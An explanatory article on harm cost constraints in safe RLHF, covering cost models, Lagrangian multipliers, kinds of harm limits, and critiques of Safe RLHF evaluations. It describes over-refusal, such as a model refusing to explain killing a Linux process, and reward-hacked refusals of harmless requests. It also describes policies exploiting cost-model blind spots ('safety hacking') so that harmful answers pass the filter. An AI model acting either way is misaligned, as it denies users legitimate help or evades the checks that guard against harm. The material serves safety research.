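# Harm cost constraints and penalty weights in language model fine-tuning

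## Background: helpfulness rewards, harm costs and kinds of limit

A harm cost constraint limits how harmful a language model's responses may be while developers train it to be more helpful. One learned model scores each response for helpfulness, and another scores it for harm. Training increases the helpfulness score minus a weight times the harm score, where the weight is meant to enforce the limit. Some methods adjust the weight during training, while others fix it beforehand. Both build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

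### Training on human preferences

RLHF in its basic form has three steps, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect human judgments of its responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores how good a response is. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, the second step used about 33,000 prompts and the third about 31,000.

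The judgments are comparisons. A labeler sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and marks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

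Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$.

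The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. This shift doesn't matter for a reward, because the response with the highest score stays the same. But a limit on harm such as "at most zero" has no meaning until something besides the comparisons determines where zero lies.

The third step trains the language model itself, which is now called the policy and treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The training program samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so with too much training the policy's score can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving. Lambert's examples are wordy, confident answers that help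 nobody, and rare tokens repeated because a quirk in the reward model favors them.

The usual remedy, found in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, is a charge for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With this charge the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

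where $D$ is the distribution that prompts come from and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and the number $\beta$ sets its strength. A response that the policy makes ten times as likely as the reference model does contributes a charge of about $2.3\beta$ each time it appears. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

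The KL penalty protects the quality of the text but does not specifically improve safety. If the reference model often gives dangerous instructions, a fine-tuned model kept close to it will often give them too.

### Where a single score fails

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a question about how to become a serial killer to show why one score cannot serve both helpfulness and harmlessness. One response is less harmful because it refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other is more helpful because it is complete, well organized and does what the user asked. A labeler who may mark only one as "better" has to decide which quality matters more, and another labeler may decide differently. The reward model then learns some blend of their decisions, with a weighting of help against harm that nobody chose and nobody can read off afterwards.

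Giving more weight to caution doesn't solve the problem, because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Lambert describes an early chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), saying that it is unethical to harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert blames the developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to the deployed model more than RLHF itself, so the case is weak evidence against combining helpfulness and harmlessness in a single score. It does show that over-caution is a real failure that makes a model less useful, and why developers want to control helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

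Dai and colleagues therefore have labelers rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The labelers also mark each response as safe or unsafe, where safe means that it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the harmlessness data train a cost model, whose output $c(x,y)$ is higher for more harmful responses. The safe and unsafe marks enter the cost model's training loss and set the zero point that rankings alone don't provide, so a response with a cost above zero counts as harmful.

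### Constraint and price

With two scores in hand, developers can ask for as much helpfulness as possible within a limit on harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

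Both averages run over prompts from $D$ and responses sampled from the policy. The threshold $\tau$ is the highest mean cost allowed, so a lower $\tau$ is stricter. (Papers differ in their signs. Dai and colleagues require the mean cost plus a constant $d$ to be at most zero, which makes $\tau = -d$, and they state the objective without the KL term.)

Gradient-based training has no direct way to obey a side condition like this one. The standard device is to fold the condition into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

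$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \tau\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how strongly harm counts in the objective. Each unit of mean cost above the threshold subtracts $\lambda$ from the objective, and each unit below adds $\lambda$. During training, $\lambda$ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy meets it. If the best policy meets the limit with room to spare, $\lambda$ should settle at zero, because the limit is then not restricting the policy.

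For a given $\lambda$, the policy is again trained to maximize a single number. Expanding the Lagrangian gives each response a score of $r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$, minus its KL penalty. The remaining term, $\lambda\tau$, doesn't depend on the policy, so the threshold $\tau$ affects the policy only by changing $\lambda$. The advantage over a single reward model is that the trade-off between helpfulness and harm is now explicit and adjustable.

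With a fixed penalty weight, a harmful answer can score below a refusal, but a high enough reward reverses the ranking. For example, suppose $\lambda = 2$ and there is no KL penalty. A refusal with reward 1 and cost −1 scores $1 + 2 = 3$, while a harmful answer with reward 4 and cost 3 scores $4 - 6 = -2$. If the harmful answer's reward were 10, it would score 4 and beat the refusal. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 would put the refusal ahead again, but an answer with the same cost and a sufficiently higher reward could still beat it. Whether such an answer exists depends on how high the reward model's scores can go relative to $\lambda$. The refusal's score also includes 2 points for being safer than the threshold required, which will matter later.

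A hard limit is one that no gain in helpfulness can justify exceeding. In theory, the Lagrangian contains such a limit. The constrained problem is equivalent to choosing the policy with the highest Lagrangian value when $\lambda$ is set to make that value as low as possible. If a policy's mean cost exceeds $\tau$, this $\lambda$ is infinite, and no finite reward can offset the resulting penalty. In an actual training run, $\lambda$ is always finite, so a large enough reward can offset the penalty. Even in the ideal case, the hard limit applies only to the mean cost, not to the cost of each response.

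### Four meanings of "limit"

Dai and colleagues begin by requiring that every response the policy can give to every prompt have a cost of at most zero. They then replace this condition with one on the average cost, because reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee anything about all possible responses, and they call the result a "surrogate objective". Much of the later dispute comes from people using one word for both the original condition and the one used in training.

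The stricter per-response limit requires $c(x,y) \le \tau$ for every prompt and every response the policy can produce. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call a policy that satisfies this limit with $\tau = 0$ "critically safe", and a policy that satisfies only the average limit "expected safe". Their definition covers only the prompts in a given dataset, so a critically safe policy may still exceed the limit on other prompts. They describe the search for a critically safe model as "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

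A weaker condition requires the mean cost of the policy's responses to each prompt to be at most $\tau$. Similar conditions appear in research on contextual bandits, problems in which a learner sees a situation, picks one action and observes the result. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, give the example of a clinical trial that assigns doses partly at random. Before each assignment, the patient's risk of an adverse event under the random rule must be at most $\tau$. A particular dose drawn from the rule may carry more risk than that, but a patient's excess risk under the rule cannot be offset by another patient's lower risk.

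Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, require a language model's probability of refusing to stay above a threshold for every unsafe prompt. They call this constraint pointwise, and it applies at each prompt, but a sampled response can still comply with the request unless the threshold is 1. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study a tighter constraint, under which the action taken in each round must, with high probability, have an expected cost below the threshold. They relax it to a limit on expected cost averaged over the learner's random choice of action, because the tighter constraint often produces overly conservative behavior.

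The average-cost limit in the Lagrangian above pools all prompts, so slack on one prompt can offset a breach on another, and the result depends on which prompts are in the pool. Adding more requests for cake recipes to $D$ lowers the mean cost without changing how the policy answers a dangerous request. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that take images as well as text, addresses this dilution by limiting both the mean probability of giving real help with a harmful request, taken over harmful prompts only, and the mean probability of declining, taken over benign prompts only. Each average has its own threshold and multiplier.

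The fourth meaning also requires statistical evidence that the limit holds, because the mean cost on a finite sample can fall below $\tau$ by chance even when the true mean is above it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) compute an upper confidence bound on the mean cost from data held back from training. They release the policy only if this bound does not exceed $\tau$. Otherwise their algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The procedure is designed to keep the probability of releasing a policy that breaks the average-cost limit to at most $\delta$, for example 5%. That 5% is a probability over random samples of data, not the share of harmful responses, which can be much larger.

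An invented example shows how the four kinds of limit differ. Suppose $\tau = 0$ and there are two equally common prompts, a request for a recipe and a request for burglary advice. The policy always answers the recipe request, at a harm cost of −4. For the burglary request, a refusal has a harm cost of −2 and a useful answer has a harm cost of +6.

| Burglary requests answered | Highest cost of any response | Mean cost on the burglary prompt | Mean cost over both prompts | Limits met |
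|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 | −3 | per response, per prompt, overall average |
| 1 in 10 | +6 | −1.2 | −2.6 | per prompt, overall average |
| 1 in 2 | +6 | +2 | −1 | overall average only |

If we test the policy in the last row on 20 sampled responses, and the sample matches the true mean and spread, the 95% upper bound on the mean cost is about +0.6 and the policy fails. With 100 such responses, the bound drops to about −0.3 and the policy passes, although it still helps with half of the burglary requests.

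The kind of limit also determines how many multipliers training needs. In Hounie and colleagues' comparison, a penalty with a fixed weight corresponds to no stated constraint, a constraint on the average gives one adjustable multiplier, and a pointwise constraint gives a separate multiplier for every training example. A single $\lambda$ on the plain cost therefore corresponds to a limit on average cost, even if the developer hopes it will limit the cost of individual responses.

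Whether a weight on cost works as a hard limit on harmful outputs depends on which of the four conditions it enforces, and on whether it enforces that condition however large the reward for a breach or only until that reward grows large enough. The second question arises most sharply for a penalty weight fixed before training, because its defenders appeal to a theory of exact penalties under which a large enough finite weight is supposed to suffice. All four conditions apply to $c(x,y)$, the cost model's output, so they bound actual harm only as well as that output tracks it.

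## The harm cost model and its errors

A cost model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of text. In Safe RLHF (Dai et al.), it learns from human labels to rank responses by harm and to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below zero.

### Labels and rankings

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the labeling procedure that Safe RLHF adopts and a public dataset made with it. They took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers and had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, answer each one several times. More than 70 crowdworkers then labeled the answers in two stages. They first judged each question and answer together and marked the pair safe or unsafe under the 14 harm categories, which include hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. A pair with a dangerous question therefore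 counts as safe if the answer defuses the danger. In the second stage, the crowdworkers saw these marks and ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A fixed rule placed every safe answer above every unsafe one in the harmlessness ranking.

The larger release of BeaverTails contains 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe", surely a far higher share than in everyday use. Dai and colleagues collected their own data in the same way, with three to six responses per prompt. Each pair of responses to a prompt gives one comparison, so four responses give six comparisons and six give fifteen.

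### The loss and its zero point

Write $y_h$ for the more harmful response in a comparison and $y_\ell$ for the less harmful one. Let $s = +1$ if labelers marked a response harmful and $s = -1$ if they marked it safe. The cost model's training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_h) - c(x,y_\ell)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_h\, c(x,y_h)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_\ell\, c(x,y_\ell)\big)\big]$$

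The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The second is an ordinary classification loss, which pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. A safe response with a cost of −2 adds 0.13 to this term, and one with a cost of +2 adds 2.13.

Dai and colleagues show that the second term also fits the Bradley-Terry formula. For each prompt, they posit a hypothetical response $y_0$, which nobody has to write, that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero. Under the formula, a labeler would call $y$ more harmful than $y_0$ with probability $\sigma(c(x,y) - 0) = \sigma(c(x,y))$. Labeling $y$ "harmful" therefore works like judging it more harmful than $y_0$, and labeling it "safe" works like judging it less harmful.

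A cost of 2 corresponds roughly to an 88% chance that a labeler marks the response harmful, and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance. Much of the difference between a cost of 2 and a cost of 12 is greater certainty that the response is harmful, so a cost of 12 doesn't mean six times as much harm. The ranking term adds some information about severity, but an average of these costs still mixes severity with the model's confidence that the responses are harmful.

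The ranking term seems worth including, because training reduced harm much less when Dai and colleagues replaced the cost with the raw output of a safety classifier.

### Accuracy and human agreement

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times. In each round they gathered new responses from the latest policy, collected new labels and trained new reward and cost models. They also trained a "unified" cost model, used only for evaluation, on a balanced sample from all three rounds.

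| Cost model accuracy on test data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses is more harmful | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Safe or harmful | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

The 11-point drop in the second row coincides with a change in the data. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current policy and added the successful prompts to the data. These harder prompts probably caused the drop, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes.

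The labelers often disagreed. Dai and colleagues report 66.5% agreement on safety but don't say whether labelers were agreeing on the safe/harmful marks or on the rankings. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues found 81.7% agreement on the marks and 60.9% on the harmlessness rankings, so the 66.5% probably refers to rankings.

If so, the cost model ranks about as well as its labels allow. Suppose each labeler independently gives the majority answer with probability $p$. Two labelers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 66.5% when $p$ is about 0.79. Even a cost model that always gave the majority answer would match a single labeler's ranking at most 79% of the time, and the actual models reached 74 to 76%. On this estimate, most of the ranking error comes from disagreement between labelers, which a larger model trained on the same labels wouldn't remove.

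### Can rankings push a safe response above zero?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the loss itself is faulty. They object that comparing two harmless responses still forces one to have a higher cost, and that with enough comparisons this pressure outweighs the "safe" marks. Their method, CS-RLHF, uses a different cost model and replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty weight.

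Their toy example has a very safe response with its cost held at −0.9, and a second safe response that labelers always rank as slightly more harmful. Let $c_2$ be the cost of the second response, $N$ the number of comparisons between the two, and $K$ the number of "safe" marks on the second. The part of the loss that depends on $c_2$ is

$$-N \log \sigma(c_2 + 0.9) \;-\; K \log \sigma(-c_2)$$

Raising $c_2$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The two pressures balance where

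$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(c_2)\,\big(1 + e^{\,c_2 + 0.9}\big)$$

At $c_2 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $0.525 \times 3.72 \approx 1.95$. About two comparisons per mark are therefore enough to give a safe response a cost of +0.1, which is on the harmful side of zero. Five responses form ten pairs, or two pairs per response, so Pandit and colleagues conclude that five responses are enough.

The algebra is correct, but the published Safe RLHF loss doesn't count marks this way. As the formula above shows, each comparison in that loss adds a classification term for each of its two responses. A response in four comparisons therefore contributes four ranking terms and four classification terms, so $N = K$. The balance point is then $c_2 = -0.45$, which is still safe. For it to reach zero, $N/K$ would have to rise to 1.73. This threshold depends on the cost of the first response, but it stays above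 1 as long as that cost is negative.

The example also assumes that the first response's cost stays at −0.9, but real training adjusts both costs. If they moved to −10 and −5, the model would satisfy the ranking and both "safe" marks almost perfectly, whatever the ratio of comparisons to marks. The labels don't contradict each other, so the model can fit one without sacrificing the other. The example therefore doesn't show that the ranking term pushes the costs of safe responses above zero, though noisy labels, a penalty on large scores or poor generalization still can.

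In a second example, the same paper gives a safe response a cost of −0.92 and a harmful one a cost of 2.61, and reports a Safe RLHF loss of 12.2 even though this ordering is correct. The calculation treats the safe response as the "winner" of the comparison, but in Safe RLHF the winner is the more harmful response. Correcting the roles gives a loss of about 0.44.

### Keywords, XSTest and a doubtful threshold

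Pandit and colleagues also object that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. They report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, it gave 0.985 to a plain refusal to suggest a place for a murder, 0.598 to an account of how forensic laboratories detect poison, and 0.586 to tips for "killing time" at an airport. Their own cost model scored all three below 0.08.

The XSTest benchmark contains 250 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words and 200 harmful prompts. On responses from the Safe RLHF policy, the Safe RLHF cost model was right for 18 of the harmless prompts and 14 of the harmful ones. The CS-RLHF cost model was right for 225 and 187, close to the human reviewers' 221 and 179. On responses from the CS-RLHF policy, the Safe RLHF cost model was right for 86 harmless and 51 harmful prompts, and the CS-RLHF cost model was right for 241 and 193.

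In a larger test both policies answered 1,000 prompts, both cost models scored all the responses, and human experts checked the ones that passed.

| Responses from | Cost model | Marked safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF policy | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| CS-RLHF policy | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| CS-RLHF policy | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 56 |

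If these figures are right, the Safe RLHF cost model is close to useless, since it rejects at least 600 responses that experts consider safe. Other results make that hard to believe. Peng and colleagues scored Safe RLHF's responses with Beaver, the cost model that Dai and colleagues released, and found 90.6% of them safe. Different prompts could explain part of the gap. But Pandit and colleagues also tried the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 test examples from Safe RLHF's own dataset, and it correctly classified all 534 harmful responses but only 44 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was therefore 57.8%, barely above the 53.4% from calling everything harmful and far below the 84.5% or more that Dai and colleagues measured in every round.

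The way the scores were converted may explain these results. Raw Safe RLHF costs can be any positive or negative number, and zero separates safe responses from harmful ones. Peng and colleagues used that threshold and found a mean cost of −12.5 for Safe RLHF's responses. Pandit and colleagues report the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 without explaining how they converted them or what threshold they used. The function $\sigma$ would turn zero into 0.5 and −12.5 into almost exactly 0, yet every Safe RLHF score in their tables of examples is above 0.5, even for simple refusals. A faulty conversion, a misplaced threshold or the wrong version of the model would explain this better than keywords, which shouldn't make a model reject nearly everything. Until someone reruns the test with the raw costs and a threshold of zero, the 94 in 1,000 and the XSTest scores are weak evidence about the Safe RLHF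 cost model.

The CS-RLHF cost model is a plain safe/harmful classifier. Pandit and colleagues built it by fine-tuning the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 labeled examples, including harmless answers with alarming words and answers to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). One expert wrote and labeled well over half of the pool these examples came from. They counted a response as harmful if it contained any information that could assist misuse, whatever the user's purpose. The classifier was 98% accurate on a held-out test of only 48 examples. More convincingly, it classified 970 of the 1,000 Safe RLHF test examples correctly when they trained it on Safe RLHF's training data instead.

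A classifier's output is also easier to interpret than a Safe RLHF cost, because its average is roughly the share of responses that are harmful. But mild rudeness and a working bomb recipe can both score close to 1, so the average is a poor measure of severity.

The errors that matter most for a limit on harm are harmful responses that the classifier passes, shown in the table's last column. Of the 786 Safe RLHF responses that passed the CS-RLHF classifier, experts judged 72 (9.2%) to be harmful.

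### From learned cost to true harm

Let $c^*(x,y)$ be the cost a response deserves, for example the one that careful reviewers would settle on with unlimited time, on the same scale as the learned cost $c(x,y)$. If a policy $\pi$ meets the average-cost limit, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c^*] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c^* - c] \;\le\; \tau + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c^* - c]$$

The last term is the average amount by which the cost model underestimates harm on the trained policy's responses. If the policy meets the limit on learned cost, its true mean harm is at most that limit plus this average underestimate, and changing $\lambda$ doesn't alter the inequality.

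Random error in the cost model barely changes the average cost. If the model is off by 3 points in either direction, and the errors are unrelated to what the policy tends to write, the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. Errors don't cancel when the limit applies to each response, so a single underestimate can let a response exceed the limit.

Averaging over many responses doesn't remove systematic error. Suppose a cost model scores harmful advice 8 points too low when it is phrased as fiction. If such advice makes up 5% of the policy's responses, the model underestimates the mean cost by 0.4 points. A developer who knew this could lower $\tau$ by 0.4 to compensate. Dai and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. A threshold of −3 keeps the true mean cost at or below zero as long as the mean underestimate is at most 3 points. Nobody can measure this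 underestimate directly, because labelers mark responses as safe or harmful and don't assign true costs on this scale.

The check is easier with a yes-or-no classifier. In the last row of the table above, the CS-RLHF classifier flagged 102 of 1,000 responses, so a developer who relied on it alone would report that 10.2% were harmful. Experts found another 56 harmful responses among those that passed, so the true share is between 5.6% and 15.8%, depending on how many of the 102 were false alarms.

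More samples don't reduce this error. The confidence bound of Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues accounts for random variation in the measured average of the learned cost, and it would hold with the same confidence even if the cost model missed every harmful response phrased as fiction.

### Errors that training seeks out

The inequality is easy to misapply because its average is over the trained policy's responses, while developers usually measure a cost model's accuracy on responses from an earlier policy. Training then raises the probability of responses with high reward and low learned cost, such as harmful answers that the cost model misses.

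Training can turn a small average error in the cost model into a large one. Suppose every response has a learned cost of −1 and the threshold is 0. The true cost is also −1 for 99% of the reference model's responses, but +6 for the other 1%. The cost model looks accurate because its mean underestimate is only 0.07, and the true mean cost is −0.93. Now suppose the underestimated responses are also the most helpful, and training raises their share to 50%. The true mean cost rises to +2.5, well above the threshold, but the learned mean cost is still −1.

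The multiplier offers no protection here. The learned costs are all one point below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls toward zero, and even a huge $\lambda$ would add the same amount to every response's score. If the missed responses had a learned cost of −5, raising $\lambda$ would make things worse, because each extra unit would give them 4 more points of advantage over the safe ones.

The KL penalty only weakly discourages the change. Raising the probability of a set of responses from 1% to 50% gives a KL divergence of about 1.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Dai and colleagues used, this subtracts 0.16 points from the KL-penalized objective, so a modest gain in reward would outweigh it.

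Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove a similar result for selection instead of training. They study a system that samples $N$ responses, discards those whose learned safety score falls below a threshold $b$, and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. They speak of "safety hacking" when the returned response passes the filter but is actually unsafe. In their simplest case there are only two possible responses. The unsafe one has probability $\varepsilon$, a safety score just high enough to pass, and a slightly higher learned reward than the safe one. The system returns it whenever it appears among the samples, which happens with probability

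$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ this is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. The root-mean-square error of the safety score is only $b\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 when $b = 0.5$. So the average error can be small even when failure is nearly certain. The outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe responses dominate among the highest rewards, which a filter's overall accuracy doesn't measure. In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues found that drawing more samples made it more likely that an unsafe response that had passed the filter would outrank all the safe ones.

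Evidence from training supports the same conclusion, though most of it concerns rewards rather than harm costs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimization, in which the learned score rises while actual quality falls, recurs across training methods and model sizes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this in models that take images as well as text. In one setting, the training reward rose while a more trusted evaluator's verdicts got worse, until 42.6% of the responses counted as reward hacking. One form of hacking was refusing harmless or ambiguous requests, which models learned because the reward treated wrongly refusing and wrongly answering unequally. Safe RLHF has a similar weakness, since a very low cost raises a refusal's score $r - \lambda c$ even when the request was harmless.

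The evidence that Safe RLHF's policy exploited its cost model is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that the share of safe responses rose from 44% for Alpaca-7B to 91% after Safe RLHF according to the Beaver cost model, but only from 24% to 51% according to GPT-4. Exploitation of the cost model could produce this gap, but so could a stricter judge with harder prompts, and GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts. Human labelers in the study by Dai and colleagues marked 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful but only 2.5% of the third-round policy's, so harm as they judged it fell substantially on those prompts.

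The repeated rounds may be part of the reason. Each new cost model was trained on the latest policy's responses, including harmful ones that the previous cost model had scored too low. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining a reward model on new feedback slows over-optimization, but each further round helps less.

### Staying close and assuming the worst

One defense is to limit how far the final distribution of responses can move. Wachi and colleagues start from the reference model's responses that pass the safety filter, and call the unsafe share among them $\kappa$. If the final distribution $\pi$ has a chi-squared divergence of $\chi^2$ from that starting point, then

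$$\big|\,P_{\pi}(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2\, \kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

With $\kappa = 1\%$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the unsafe share can't exceed about 11%, no matter how many samples the system draws. The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than the KL divergence to a rare response becoming common. In the invented example above, the rise from 1% to 50% has a KL divergence of 1.6 but a chi-squared divergence of 24, so an ordinary KL penalty doesn't give the same protection. Limiting the divergence doesn't remove the original 1%, which the filter has already let through.

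Another defense is to estimate the cost pessimistically, by training several cost models and requiring the policy to meet the limit under whichever gives the highest mean cost. If the true cost function is among them, the true mean cost is at most $\tau$ and the error term disappears. But models trained on the same labels tend to make the same errors. If all of them give a low cost to harmful advice phrased as fiction, taking the highest of their costs doesn't help. A very wide range of cost models makes the constraint too strict, because some of them will score almost any useful answer as harmful.

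*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a general version of this idea. Its algorithm alternates between finding the worst objective in a set of plausible ones and improving the policy against it, and the paper proves that the algorithm converges under certain conditions. The paper also tests it on safety training, using data from Safe RLHF and Pythia-70m, a very small language model. The objectives in that test applied different multipliers to the same cost function, so the observed convergence is not evidence that the algorithm protects against a wrong cost model.

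## How the multiplier is adjusted during training

Safe RLHF trains its policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which extends proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that weights the harm penalty. Each training step updates the policy using the current $\lambda$ and then updates $\lambda$.

### One training step

The policy first answers a batch of prompts. Dai and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1.2, which produces unlikely wordings somewhat more often than the policy's own probabilities would. The reward model and the cost model then score each finished response.

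Next comes the KL penalty. For a single response it is $\beta k$, where $k = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Dai and colleagues charge half of it to the reward and half to the cost:

$$\hat r = r - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,k, \qquad \hat c = c + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,k$$

PPO needs to know which parts of a response to encourage. Two further networks, the critics, predict the final $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ from an unfinished response, and the program compares these predictions with what followed. This gives two advantages for each token (a word or part of a word). The reward advantage $A_r$ is positive if things turned out more helpful than predicted, and the cost advantage $A_c$ is positive if they turned out more harmful. The program combines them into one number:

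$$A = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,A_r \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,A_c$$

Suppose a token has $A_r = 2$ and $A_c = 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the two advantages have equal weight, so $A = 0.5$ and the update makes the token more likely. At $\lambda = 3$ the cost has three quarters of the weight, so $A = -0.25$ and the update makes the token less likely. PPO clips each update, which removes most of the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 10% at a time. The policy also keeps training on Alpaca's example answers, which helps preserve its general abilities.

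Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the policy updates from growing with the multiplier. It also affects the KL penalty. Substituting $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ into the combined score gives

$$\frac{\hat r - \lambda \hat c}{1+\lambda} \;=\; \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,k$$

The KL penalty has the same strength at every $\lambda$, while the weight on cost never exceeds 1. A huge multiplier can therefore make helpfulness irrelevant, but it can't outweigh the pull of the reference model. If the reference model often gives a harmful answer, the policy pays to move away from it even when $\lambda$ is a million. (The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference charges the full $\beta k$ to both scores, which doubles the KL penalty but leaves it equally independent of $\lambda$.)

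Some newer algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), have no critic. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and measures each score in standard deviations from the group's mean. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues point out in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) that if GRPO standardizes $r - \lambda c$ as a single score, changing $\lambda$ also changes the standard deviation it divides by. They instead standardize the reward and the cost separately before combining them, which made training more stable in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

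But with separate standardization, $\lambda$ weights cost in standard deviations instead of points. If a prompt has two responses with costs of −5.1 and −4.9, the gap between them counts as much as a gap between −5 and +5. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by using costs that are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With the graded costs of Safe RLHF, separate standardization would push the policy to favor some responses over others that are equally harmless.

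### How fast the price moves

After scoring a batch, Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k - \tau)$$

Here $k$ counts the updates, $\alpha$ is a step size and $\bar c_k$ is a moving average of recent costs. The bracket is the excess of the average cost over the limit. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. The factor $\lambda_k$ appears on the right because the update follows the slope of the Lagrangian's constraint term with respect to $\ln \lambda$. That term is $\lambda$ times the excess, and its slope with respect to $\ln \lambda$ is the same.

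In the second and third rounds, $\alpha = 0.04$. If $\lambda$ starts at 1 and the average cost is 2 points above the limit, the first update adds $0.04 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.08$ to $\ln\lambda$, which raises $\lambda$ to $e^{0.08} \approx 1.083$. If the cost is still 2 points above the limit at the second update, that update adds $0.04 \times 1.083 \times 2 \approx 0.087$ to $\ln\lambda$. When the average cost is 2 points below the limit, each update subtracts from $\ln\lambda$ instead, so $\lambda$ falls.

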